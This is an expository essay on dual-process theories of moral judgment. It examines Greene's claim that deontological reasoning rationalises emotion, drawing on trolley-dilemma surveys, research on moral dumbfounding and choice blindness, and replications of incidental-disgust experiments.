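# Dual-process theories of moral judgment and the claim that rule-based moral reasoning rationalises emotion

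## The claim and the background it needs

Dual-process theories of moral judgment hold that people judge right and wrong using two kinds of mental process: a fast, automatic one that often involves emotion, and a slow one that uses conscious reasoning. In *The Secret Joke of Kant’s Soul* (2008), the American psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene linked these processes to an old dispute in ethics between views based on rights and duties and views based on consequences. He argued that emotion drives most judgments about rights and duties, that the philosophy defending those judgments is largely rationalisation, and that weighing consequences is more likely to involve real reasoning.

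### Three trolley cases

Much of the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, imagined cases in which harming one person would save several others. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track, next to a very large man, and can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path, which will kill him.

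In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) presented these cases to 70,000 visitors to a website they had built mainly to study the ethics of self-driving cars. For each case, they asked, "What should the man in blue (the bystander) do?" On average across the 42 countries, 81% said he should flip the switch and 51% said he should push.

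An obvious explanation is that pushing uses the man as a tool, while flipping the switch does not. In *The Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) tested this by asking whether the rescue would still work if the one person vanished just before the bystander acted. It would in the switch case but not in the footbridge case, where the man's body is what stops the trolley. Thomson then used the loop case to show that this explanation was too simple. In this case, the side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley would reach them anyway if the one person's body did not stop it. The rescue now depends on that person being there, just as it depends on the man in the footbridge case. Yet Thomson thought it was still permissible to flip the switch, since an extra bit of track could hardly make a major moral difference.

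Most people agree with Thomson. In the survey by Awad and colleagues, 72% chose to flip the switch in the loop case. If people objected only to using a person, that figure should be close to the one for the footbridge case, but it is much closer to the one for the switch case. The nine-point drop from the switch case to the loop case may mean that people give some weight to whether a person is used, though many find it hard to say whether the bystander in the loop case intends the death or merely foresees it. Thomson focused on the means of rescue. She argued that shoving a man infringes a right of his even if no trolley hits him, whereas turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights.

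These percentages may not represent people in general, because the participants were volunteers. Among those who filled in an optional survey about themselves, three-quarters were men and three-quarters were under 32. The figure for pushing is also higher than the older literature suggests. Thomson reported that everybody she had asked rejected it, and Greene described rejection as the consensus. Awad and colleagues cite other research in which acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices rose over several decades, to between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990. The order of the cases looks more reliable than the exact percentages. In all 42 countries, approval was highest for switch, then loop, then footbridge. A theory therefore has to explain a thirty-point gap between switch and footbridge, which have the same death toll, without predicting that nearly everyone would refuse to push.

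### Two theories and two labels

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that moral properties such as rightness depend only on consequences. The standard example is utilitarianism. The classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, held that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone equally, than any other act available to the agent.

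Deontology judges choices by something other than their consequences, usually by rules about duties and rights. In the familiar versions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) sets out, certain choices are wrong however good their results. For example, a person may not kill an innocent even to stop others from committing more killings of the same kind. Deontology also permits some choices that simple consequentialism forbids, such as a parent saving her own child rather than two strangers. The theories disagree most clearly about a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five dying ones. If the choice has no other relevant effects, simple consequentialism requires the killing and deontology forbids it.

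If a deontological judgment is one that a person makes out of respect for a moral rule, then a judgment that springs from emotion cannot be deontological, and Greene's thesis is false by definition. He therefore defined the judgments by their typical content, however the person reached them. A deontological judgment favours a characteristically deontological conclusion, such as "it's wrong despite the benefits". A utilitarian judgment (Greene wrote "consequentialist", but most researchers have settled on "utilitarian") favours a characteristically utilitarian one, such as "better to save more lives". Thomson's verdict on the switch case thus counts as utilitarian, although she was no utilitarian, because utilitarians can justify it easily while deontologists need a more elaborate argument. For the same reason, a utilitarian who condemns the organ-harvesting surgeon has made a deontological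 judgment.

Greene defended the move with a story about tropical islanders whose dictionary defines water as a clear, drinkable liquid. When a young islander shows an elder ice on a mountaintop, the elder tells her it cannot be water. His answer follows from the dictionary's definition, but ice is water. Greene suggested that philosophers may likewise have defined deontology without knowing its underlying nature.

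Researchers now apply the labels routinely. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, for instance, counted a "no" to flipping the switch or pushing the man as deontological and a "yes" as utilitarian, based on the answer alone. The philosopher Guy Kahane, in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality*, follows the usage reluctantly and calls it "highly misleading at best". Utilitarianism also requires large sacrifices for distant strangers, gives family no inherent priority and rejects punishment for its own sake, and someone who would push the man may accept none of this. The labels do no harm as long as they describe only the answers. Greene also suggests that a common psychology underlies both the answers and the philosophy, a hypothesis that the definition leaves open.

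### Feeling or reasoning

The argument over where moral judgments come from is much older than the trolley problem. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that morality rests on sentiment. He wrote that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you will find motives, actions and facts, but no wrongness until you look into yourself and notice a feeling of disapproval. On his account, people can use reason to work out what an act will bring about, but reason alone cannot make them care.

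A few decades later, Immanuel Kant put the source of morality in reason. He held that moral requirements bind any being that can reason, whatever it feels, and he denied moral worth to a kind act done only out of sympathy. He also wrote that people should treat humanity always as an end and never as a means only, and the objection to using the man on the bridge clearly derives from this rule.

In the twentieth century, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg built a research programme on the view that moral judgment comes from reasoning. He told people stories such as that of Heinz, who must steal a drug or let his wife die, and scored their explanations instead of their verdicts. He sorted the explanations into six stages, from fear of punishment to principles that apply to everyone. This scoring relies on the assumption that the reasons people state reflect the thinking behind their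 judgments, which later psychologists came to doubt.

Greene arranged the possibilities in a grid by whether each kind of judgment is mainly emotional or mainly "cognitive". He put "cognitive" in quotation marks because emotions process information too. In his sense, a "cognitive" representation is neutral. A person can think of a car, for example, without any automatic urge to approach or avoid it, and so can combine the thought freely with others. An emotional representation quickly and automatically makes a person inclined to respond in a particular way, sometimes without their being aware of it.

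| | Utilitarian judgments mainly emotional | Utilitarian judgments mainly "cognitive" |
|---|---|---|
| **Deontological judgments mainly emotional** | Haidt | Greene |
| **Deontological judgments mainly "cognitive"** | The historical stereotype | Kohlberg |

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed that nearly all moral judgments come from intuition, with reasons mostly following afterwards. The historical stereotype links consequentialism to emotion, through Hume and Adam Smith, and deontology to reason, through Kant. Greene reverses this, linking consequentialism to reason and deontology to emotion. Kohlberg fits this classification a little loosely, since by Greene's account he favoured deontology and would probably have called it more "cognitive" than consequentialism.

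Greene agreed with Hume that all moral judgment needs some emotion. He proposed that the emotion behind utilitarian judgments works like a currency, indicating how much each thing matters, while the emotion behind deontological judgments works like an alarm.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron's position does not fit in the grid. He held that people make non-consequentialist judgments by rules of thumb, and he did not regard emotion as essential to them. On this view, an intuition can be automatic without being emotional. Kahane considers it a truism that deontological judgments rest on intuition, but far from settled that emotion drives them. Evidence that someone answered quickly is therefore not, by itself, evidence that emotion produced the answer.

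### Five claims that travel together

Writers on both sides often treat the following as a single thesis:

1. Emotion causes deontological judgments.
2. Utilitarian judgments need deliberation, meaning slow, conscious thought.
3. People produce the reasons they give for moral rules after they have already judged.
4. Deontological philosophy is itself a rationalisation of that kind.
5. Deontological intuitions therefore deserve less trust.

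Greene argued for all five claims, though he allowed for exceptions. The claims are separate, and one imaginary respondent is enough to show this. Ruth refuses to push the man off the bridge and explains that nobody may use another person as a tool.

Suppose sudden alarm caused her refusal. Her neighbour Tom may still say "push" just as fast, because five deaths strike him at once as worse than one. Emotion would then have caused the deontological judgment, but the utilitarian one would have needed no deliberation. Kahane defends a similar view. He largely grants that deontological judgments rest on intuition, but denies that utilitarian judgments are special in resting on deliberation. His example is a murderer at the door who asks where your friend is hiding. Most people find it obvious that they should lie, which is the utilitarian answer, although Kant insisted on telling the truth.

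Even if Tom did have to work his answer out step by step, that wouldn't show whether Ruth's explanation is true. She may have learned years ago that people must not be used as tools, and felt alarm because she saw that pushing would break that rule. Her stated reason would then correctly explain why she refused, even though it worked through a feeling.

Alternatively, Ruth may have come up with her explanation after making her judgment. Greene shows how one could detect this using the example of a friend, Alice, who praises some of her dates for their wit and faults others for being self-absorbed, but who turns out to have liked everyone at least six foot four and nobody shorter. Detecting rationalisation requires finding a factor that predicts a person's judgments and has no plausible connection with the reasons she gives. The loop case provides a similar test for Ruth. If she would flip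 the switch there, where the bystander also uses a person, her principle cannot fully explain her refusal to push.

Even so, a philosopher could have reached Ruth's principle by argument. *Does Neuroscience Undermine Deontological Moral Theory?* grants Greene his main brain findings for the sake of argument but rejects his philosophical conclusion. Deontological theories cover far more than close-up physical harm, so an emotional alarm triggered by such harm cannot predict most of their content. One dilemma from Greene's research concerns hiring a black-market surgeon to kidnap a stranger and cut out his eye for a transplant. The researchers classed it as impersonal, the type they associated with less emotional brain activity, yet 97% of their subjects condemned it, as most deontologists presumably would.

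Even if the philosophers were rationalising too, the feeling behind their arguments could still be a good guide. Someone who backs away from a strange dog may be right to do so, even if they can't explain why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013), in *Is Deontology A Heuristic?*, takes the middle position that deontological thinking may be a moral rule of thumb that generally works well but sometimes fails. To get from rationalisation to distrust of the feelings, Greene needed a further premise, that they respond to things that do not matter morally, such as whether a harm is "up close and personal". He thought evolution had left people with that sensitivity. If he is right, the doubt extends to people like Ruth who have no philosophical theory to defend.

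Anyone who surveys people's values, such as a hospital committee consulting the public about scarce organs or a pollster asking about the limits of self-defence, has to decide how to treat a reply like Ruth's. If her reason caused her answer, they can record it as one of her values and use it to predict her answers to new cases. If she made it up afterwards, it will mislead them. For example, a committee that took "never use a person" at face value would expect people to refuse to flip the switch in the loop case, where 72% chose to flip it. And if deontological intuitions deserve less trust, there is an argument for discounting her answer as well as her reason. That would be much more serious, and showing that she felt alarmed or that her explanation came late would not be enough to justify it.

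## Reasons given after the judgment

Ruth refused to push the man off the bridge and explained that nobody may use another person as a tool. Her explanation is a post-hoc rationalisation if she gives it sincerely but that principle did not cause her refusal. If she knows she was merely squeamish and quotes Kant to impress her neighbour, she is lying. If the thought of using a person did stop her, but all she can say is "I just couldn't", she has a reason that she can't put into words. If she worked the case out carefully before refusing and told Tom about it an hour later, she is justifying her judgment with an accurate account of the reasoning that produced it.

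Rationalisations can be good arguments. They are hard to detect because an observer usually sees the judgment and the reason given for it, but not whether the reason led to the judgment.

### The social intuitionist model

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, proposed that rationalisation is the normal case. He defined a moral intuition as a judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a sense of good or bad attached, and without any awareness of having weighed evidence or drawn an inference. Moral reasoning has steps, and the person is conscious of at least some of them. His social intuitionist model has six links, which Ruth and Tom can illustrate:

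1. Intuitive judgment: Ruth hears about the footbridge, and it strikes her at once that pushing is wrong.
2. Post-hoc reasoning: she searches for arguments that support the judgment she has already made.
3. Reasoned persuasion: she puts those arguments to Tom. If they move him, Haidt's hypothesis is that they do so by triggering a new intuition in him, not by the force of their logic.
4. Social persuasion: Tom likes Ruth, so merely knowing her verdict shifts his own.
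5. Reasoned judgment: Ruth reasons her way to a conclusion that overrides her intuition. Haidt expected this to be rare, and to happen mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare.
6. Private reflection: Ruth imagines being one of the five, which gives her a second intuition that conflicts with the first. She follows the stronger one, or chooses between them by applying a rule.

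Haidt treated links 1 to 4 as the core of the model and thought links 5 and 6 operate less often. In his model, reasoning influences moral judgments mostly through conversation. He argued that people reasoning in private are like a lawyer with a client to defend. He cited an experiment in which students with strong views on the death penalty read research on both sides. They uncritically accepted the studies that supported their views and looked much harder for faults in the others.

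Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative to theories like Kohlberg's, not as an established fact, because much of his evidence came from outside the study of morality. The model allows that people sometimes reason their way to a moral judgment, so a single such case would not refute it. The dispute is over how often this happens. The model applies to Tom's quick "push" as much as to Ruth's refusal.

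### Explaining a choice one did not make

The classic evidence that people misreport the causes of their choices comes from a study of consumer choice rather than moral judgment. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer suggested it.

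These shoppers were wrong about what had influenced them, but they may have been right about what they had thought. Someone who handled the pairs from left to right and thought the last felt softest could have reported that thought correctly without knowing what had caused it. People judging a moral case usually have a good reason they could report, but she had none because the stockings did not differ.

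Later researchers had people explain choices they had not made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment on choice blindness, in which participants picked the more attractive of two women's faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. On three of the fifteen trials, a card trick left them holding the face they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps when they happened, and some justified their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

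Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used the same trick to study moral opinions. They recruited 160 people in a park and asked them to rate twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The experimenter then asked them to read out three of their answers and explain them. By then, a lightly glued slip of paper had come off the page, which reversed the meaning of two of the three statements but left the ratings unchanged.

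Participants caught slightly fewer than half of the reversals, even counting those they did not claim to have noticed until the experimenter explained the trick. 69% of participants missed at least one. Three raters who did not know the participants' original views judged that 53% had argued unequivocally for the opposite view at least once. The original opinions were not lukewarm, since the missed reversals had moved participants' answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People with stronger views caught more of the changes, but even when they had chosen 1 or 9, they missed 31%.

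A reason that supports the opposite answer can't have caused the original one, so this is unusually clear evidence of post-hoc rationalisation. It doesn't show that people had no reasons for their original answers, because nobody asked for any before the statements were reversed. The result also doesn't fit easily with Haidt's model. Hall and colleagues point out that if gut feelings had produced the answers, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. They suggest that arguing, even after the fact, shapes moral opinions more than sentiment-based theories allow.

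One of the reversed principles bears directly on Greene's thesis because it concerned whether being moral means following society's rules or weighing consequences. The reversal made people who had chosen rules appear to have chosen consequences, and vice versa. The researchers found no difference between the statements in how often people noticed the change. With only about 40 trials per statement, they could easily have missed a modest difference, and obeying society's rules is not the same as respecting rights. Still, their results give no evidence that people find it harder to make up reasons about consequences than about rules.

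### Julie and Mark

Haidt's best-known evidence came from rebutting people's reasons for a moral judgment and seeing whether they still held it. In *Moral dumbfounding*, a departmental report from Lund University, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) presented a study of about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one of the study's stories, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer played devil's advocate against anyone who said this was wrong. According to Haidt, people mentioned inbreeding until they remembered the contraception, then argued that the siblings would be hurt, although the story made clear they weren't. Many finally said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong.

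Only 20% of the students had approved at the start, and 32% approved at the end. Haidt and his co-authors called the response of the rest moral dumbfounding, which means keeping a moral judgment while admitting that one cannot give a reason for it. A dumbfounded person is not strictly rationalising, since she admits she has run out of reasons. But her keeping the judgment suggests that it did not depend on the reasons she gave earlier. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) names people's inability to give a rational basis for strong moral convictions as a central motivation for intuitionist theories. The study was influential even though it was small and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

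*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) tested the suspicion that participants did not believe the story. First, 24 students rated how believable its details were on a scale from 0 to 100. They readily accepted that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20). The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the act. None of the 21 changed their minds, and 15 said that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By the usual standard, those 15 were dumbfounded. Yet all 21 also said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the experimenter pointed out the mismatch, most explained that they had felt pressure to drop their reasons, or had taken the instructions to mean that they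 should assume no harm.

In a third study, the researchers looked for people who had no reason to condemn the siblings, meaning those who accepted that nobody came to harm and also thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen of 53 students met both conditions, and ten of them had no objection to what Julie and Mark did. The researchers interviewed the other four. Two changed one of their answers and a third explained that he had only been reporting the social norm, which left one dumbfounded person among the 53 students.

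By these figures, 29% of the students without a reason condemned the act, against about 82% of the others. If reasons had no effect on judgment, there should have been no such gap. But the gap could also arise if condemning an act makes people believe that it is harmful. Haidt had raised this objection against earlier research on abortion, where opposition to abortion might cause the belief that life begins at conception, rather than result from it. Royzman and colleagues accept that some of their participants may have inferred that the act was harmful from their view that it was wrong. They reply that people who sincerely believe in a harm do have a reason, however they came to believe in it. That is a good answer to the charge of dumbfounding, but not to the charge of rationalisation, which depends entirely on whether the belief caused the judgment or the judgment caused the belief.

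There is some evidence that beliefs about harm shape moral judgments, and some that they follow them. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) argued that people condemn such acts for their risks, just as they condemn a drunk driver who gets home without hurting anyone. Among 238 American adults, those who thought harm had been more likely also judged a similar story about two cousins more harshly (a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match). In a further experiment, drawing participants' attention to harms that could have happened but did not made their judgments more severe. On the other side, Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla, in *Anger, disgust and presumption of harm in reaction to taboo breaking behaviours*, gave some participants a second mental task while they considered harmless taboo violations. In two experiments, people presumed symbolic harm only when they did not have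 the extra task. This suggests that seeing this kind of harm takes effort and may come after the condemnation.

### Holding a reason and using it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or rationalizations*, objected that agreeing with a reason does not show that it produced the judgment. In their example, a man turns down a swim because it is too much effort. When his friend adds that a surfing competition will have made the beach crowded, he replies, "Yeah exactly!" He endorses this second reason even though he had decided before hearing it.

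They had some evidence that this happens with Julie and Mark. Of the 502 participants in their largest study, 125 said there was nothing wrong with what the siblings did, and 66 of those 125 had also endorsed one of the two beliefs that Royzman and colleagues treated as a reason for condemning it. The belief had not led these 66 people to condemn the act, so finding it in someone who does condemn the act is weak evidence that it caused the condemnation.

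McHugh and colleagues therefore stopped excluding everyone who endorsed a reason. They excluded only those who had also mentioned it unprompted when explaining their judgment. If the reason was harm, participants also had to have applied it consistently, by condemning boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general, to be excluded. Under this rule, 69 of the 345 remaining participants (20%) counted as dumbfounded.

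I would not put much weight on that percentage, though the objection behind it is sound.

Hardly anyone holds a harm principle that forbids every risky activity, and a person can consistently enjoy rugby while thinking that incest endangers families. A participant may also be moved by a reason that she doesn't type into the response box. The raw count is easier to interpret. Of the 502 participants, 88 (18%) said that the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. Even under Royzman and colleagues' stricter rule, nine of the 84 people who remained were dumbfounded. Dumbfounding therefore does occur, but much less often than the original interviews suggested.

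McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, looked for moral dumbfounding outside the West and in cases other than taboos, including Heinz's theft of the drug and the footbridge dilemma. Participants read counterarguments and then chose between "There is nothing wrong", "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" and "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason". The table uses their reported counts to show, among participants who called each act wrong, the share who said they couldn't think of a reason.

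| Act | China (42 people) | India (181) | Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man off the footbridge | 29% | 34% | 28% |
| Stealing the drug | 29% | 15% | 20% |
| Sex between siblings | 30% | 30% | not asked |
| Eating flesh from a corpse | 35% | 30% | not asked |
| Breaking a promise to a dying mother | not asked | not asked | 33% |
| Eating the family's dead dog | not asked | not asked | 24% |

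Roughly three in ten of those who condemned pushing the man could not say why, even though the act kills someone. The other seven in ten said they had a valid reason. These figures can't show whether deontological judgments are especially likely to lack reasons, because the questionnaire didn't give people who approved an equivalent option. Someone like Tom, who says "push" but can't explain why five deaths outweigh one, would have chosen "There is nothing wrong".

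If people's judgments depend on their reasons, making reasons harder to find should weaken the judgments. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), a preregistered study by McHugh's group, tested this by giving some of its 1,686 participants a second task that occupied working memory. Under this cognitive load, people gave fewer reasons and were more often dumbfounded, but they did not change their judgments. This evidence is stronger than the group's earlier results, in which load reduced reason-giving in only two of four studies (McHugh et al., 2018). *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes on the research, adds that the large study found no evidence either way for the story of Julie and Mark alone.

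The result is consistent with Haidt's view that giving reasons is separate, effortful work. It is also consistent with Ruth having adopted her principle years ago after thinking hard about it, since she could now apply it without effort and still struggle to explain it while doing a second task.

### Which principles people can state

Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested whether people could state principles that fit their moral judgments. Online participants judged pairs of cases that differed in one respect. They judged harm caused by acting worse than harm caused by failing to act, harm intended as a means worse than harm merely foreseen, and harm involving physical contact worse than harm without it. The researchers asked people who had judged the two cases in a pair differently to explain why.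 About four in five gave an adequate explanation when the difference was between acting and failing to act, about three in five when it was physical contact, and only about a third when it was intention.

All three distinctions favour characteristically deontological answers, so the results do not support a single verdict on deontological reasons. Most people can say that they treat acts as worse than omissions, and that may well be why they judge as they do. Most can't say that they are responding to intention, so any other reason they give is probably a rationalisation. But many moral philosophers consider intention a good reason for judging two harms differently, so these people may have a good reason that they cannot state. They are unlike Greene's Alice, who judged her dates by height while talking about their wit.

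Philosophers are a useful test because they can state principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a foreseen side effect. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups a series of moral cases in different orders. People who consider a footbridge-type case first tend to judge a switch-type case more harshly afterwards, and so to treat the two alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as the other groups. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), by the same researchers, reported that order still influenced philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases when they had to pause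 and think first, and even when they reported expertise on the issue.

Revising a principle to fit one's judgments about cases is a respectable method in ethics, but the order in which the cases appear should not affect the result. Philosophers who cited the doctrine as the ground of their verdicts would have left out that the order had helped lead them to accept it. The same applies to those whom the order led to reject the doctrine, which is the less deontological position.

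Claim 3, that people produce their reasons after they have judged, is therefore true of many moral reasons but unproven as a general rule. No experiment here measures how often people do this in ordinary life, and thoughts about harm can change judgments. The evidence also isn't specific to deontological reasons. People invented explanations for choosing stockings and for preferring consequences to rules, much as some hypnotised participants invented faults in a blameless character after a trigger word made them feel disgust. Greene's charge against deontological philosophers needs separate evidence about those philosophers.

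An invented reason may still be useful. In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), Cushman argued that habits, instincts and social norms often carry useful information, although they do not work by weighing costs and benefits. After acting on one of them, people work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then adopt them. Those beliefs and desires did not cause the action, but they can put the information into a form that people can reason with. Suppose a cook always boils kidney beans hard because her mother did. When a guest asks why, she decides that they must be poisonous otherwise. That was not her reason, but it is true, and she can use it when she tries a new recipe.

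Ruth may likewise have invented her principle and still have identified something that triggered her alarm. If she adopts the principle, it may also cause her next judgment, and her explanation of that judgment will then be correct. But an invented reason can be false, as when a shopper concludes that the stockings on the right have a finer knit.

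## Whether emotion causes moral judgments

Suppose Ruth feels a surge of dread as she pictures herself pushing the man, and says that it would be wrong. The dread could have played any of four roles:

- It caused her judgment. Without it, she would have had no objection to pushing.
- It amplified her judgment. She would have objected anyway, but the dread made pushing seem worse.
- It followed from her judgment. She decided that pushing was wrong, and this made her feel dread.
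- It directed her attention. The dread made her notice something about the case, such as that the man had not agreed to die, and that fact persuaded her.

Claim 1, that emotion causes deontological judgments, is strongest if Ruth's dread caused her judgment. If the dread only followed her judgment, something else must have caused the judgment. Huebner, Dwyer and Hauser (2009) favour this view in *The role of emotion in moral psychology*, arguing that people judge by working out who caused what and with what intention, and that emotion often comes afterwards. If the dread drew Ruth's attention to a fact, both the dread and the fact helped to cause her judgment, and she could truthfully give that fact as her reason.

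### An experiment that could separate the roles

To tell these roles apart, an experimenter would have to strengthen people's feelings about a case without changing the facts or what people believe about them. It would help to test an innocent act, a wrongful act, and the same wrongful act with every relevant fact pointed out beforehand. The table shows how a stronger feeling should affect judgments.

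| Role of emotion | Innocent act | Wrongful act | Wrongful act, facts already pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the judgment | Now seems wrong | Seems worse | Seems worse |
| Amplifies the judgment | No change | Seems worse | Seems worse |
| Directs attention | No change | Seems worse | No change |
| Follows from the judgment | No change | No change | No change |

A further test would be to weaken the dread people feel. If they object to pushing only because of that dread, they should stop objecting when it fades.

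Most ways of changing how people feel about a case also change what they know about it. A description of the man's screams, for example, adds information as well as horror. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on incidental emotion, a feeling whose source has nothing to do with the case. They have mostly used disgust because, as Landy and Goodwin (2015) explain in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, people can feel disgusted when nobody has done anything wrong, whereas anger usually involves the thought that somebody has. This method keeps the facts constant, but it tests the effect of Ruth's dread only indirectly. Even if a bad smell had no effect on her judgment, her horror at the thought of pushing might still have caused that judgment.

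### Disgust from hypnosis, smells and dirty desks

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised 64 highly suggestible people and told them they would feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often", and would forget the instruction. The participants then read stories about six acts, including bribery, shoplifting and sex between second cousins, and rated how wrong each act was. Each story had two versions with the same meaning, such as a congressman who "will take bribes" or "is often bribed". Among the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction, wrongness ratings averaged 73.9 out of 100 for stories with their trigger word and 64.7 for the others.

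The difference ranged from 24 points for the story about the cousins to about zero for the story about a man who ate his dead dog. It was statistically significant for only two of the six stories. In a second experiment, with 63 people, the average difference was four points.

The second experiment also included an innocent act, which is the best way to test whether disgust causes a moral judgment or only amplifies one. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. His average wrongness rating was 2.7 out of 100 without the trigger word and 14.0 with it. Greene reported that many of the disgusted participants thought Dan's behaviour somewhat wrong. In *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, May (2014) traced this description to an earlier manuscript of the study. He calculated that "many" meant about 20%, whose ratings were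 described in the manuscript only as above 15. Only two of the 63 participants rated Dan above 65. The hypnosis made a few people suspicious of Dan, but most still saw little or nothing wrong with his behaviour.

Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Jordan induced disgust without hypnosis in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008). They exposed some people to a bad smell, put others in a filthy room, asked others to recall a disgusting experience, and showed others a revolting film clip. In the smell experiment, people made moral judgments on a seven-point scale, with lower numbers meaning stronger condemnation. The average was 3.75 without the smell and about 3.2 with it, whether the smell was mild or strong. In the other three experiments, disgust affected moral judgments only among people unusually aware of their bodily sensations.

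May compares disgust's effects on moral judgment with the effect of an easy-to-read font, and on this rough comparison they are about the same size. In one font experiment, people gave an act an average wrongness rating of 7.5 out of 10 when they read the story in an easy font after three stories in a difficult one, and 8.7 when they read it in a difficult font after three in an easy one.

### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

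Greene called the hypnosis and dirty-desk experiments "more powerful and direct evidence" than the correlations he had described earlier. That was reasonable at the time, because the experimenters had changed people's feelings instead of just measuring them.

Landy and Goodwin later combined the results of 50 experiments on incidental disgust, 19 of them unpublished. They measured the effect as *d*, the difference between the average judgments of the disgusted and comparison groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Overall, *d* was 0.11. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect.

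The average effect was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which suggests that positive results were more likely to be published. Landy and Goodwin then applied a standard correction that estimates the results of missing studies, and the effect fell to −0.01. The correction relies on assumptions about which studies are missing, so the exact figure is less certain than the overall pattern. Even 0.11 could be too high, because many of the methods may have provoked disapproval as well as disgust. For example, someone who has to work at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and annoyance could make her judge other people more harshly.

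Tastes and smells seemed to affect moral judgments more than pictures did. The largest of these effects came from an experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011), in which 57 people drank a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water. The tonic made moral judgments much harsher than water did, with a *d* of 1.09. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment 11 times with 1,137 people in total. Those who drank the tonic found it disgusting, rating it 5.8 out of 7 on average, but their wrongness ratings averaged 70.7 out of 100, compared with 68.9 after water and 71.3 after fruit punch. One analysis found a reliable difference between the tonic and water, but disgust is a poor explanation for it because the pleasant-tasting fruit punch led to equally harsh judgments.

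Other large replications also failed. In *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, Johnson, Wortman and colleagues (2016) tested 1,412 people and found no effect of disgust, and no sign that an effect depended on how sensitive people were to their bodily states. In *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated two experiments in which feeling clean had made people more lenient. Their samples gave them at least a 99% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones, but they found almost no effect.

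Schnall's laboratory, in the University of Cambridge's *Emotions and Morality*, points out that other researchers have replicated and extended its disgust finding. But if failures are less likely to be published, we would expect some published successes even if there were no effect. The large replications deserve more weight because the researchers committed to their methods in advance or tested far more people. Laurent and Li (2024), however, describe the doubts about replication as unresolved in *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*.

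Laurent and Li studied disgust at the person being judged, rather than incidental disgust. Some participants read that a man named John snacks on dead skin from his feet, and others read that he snacks on chips. In both versions, he then committed the same offence. Participants rated John's character as more immoral when he ate skin (4.6 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale), but did not rate his offence as significantly worse. Disgust at someone may therefore affect judgments of their character more than judgments of their actions.

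Even a strong effect of incidental disgust would not have specifically supported claim 1. Utilitarians also condemn bribery and shoplifting, so harsher judgments of these acts are not distinctively deontological. Landy and Goodwin mention one experiment that did use cases of killing one person to save several. Subliminal images of disgusted faces made people judge the killing as *less* wrong on average, although people who were not easily disgusted judged it as more wrong.

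### Amusement and anger

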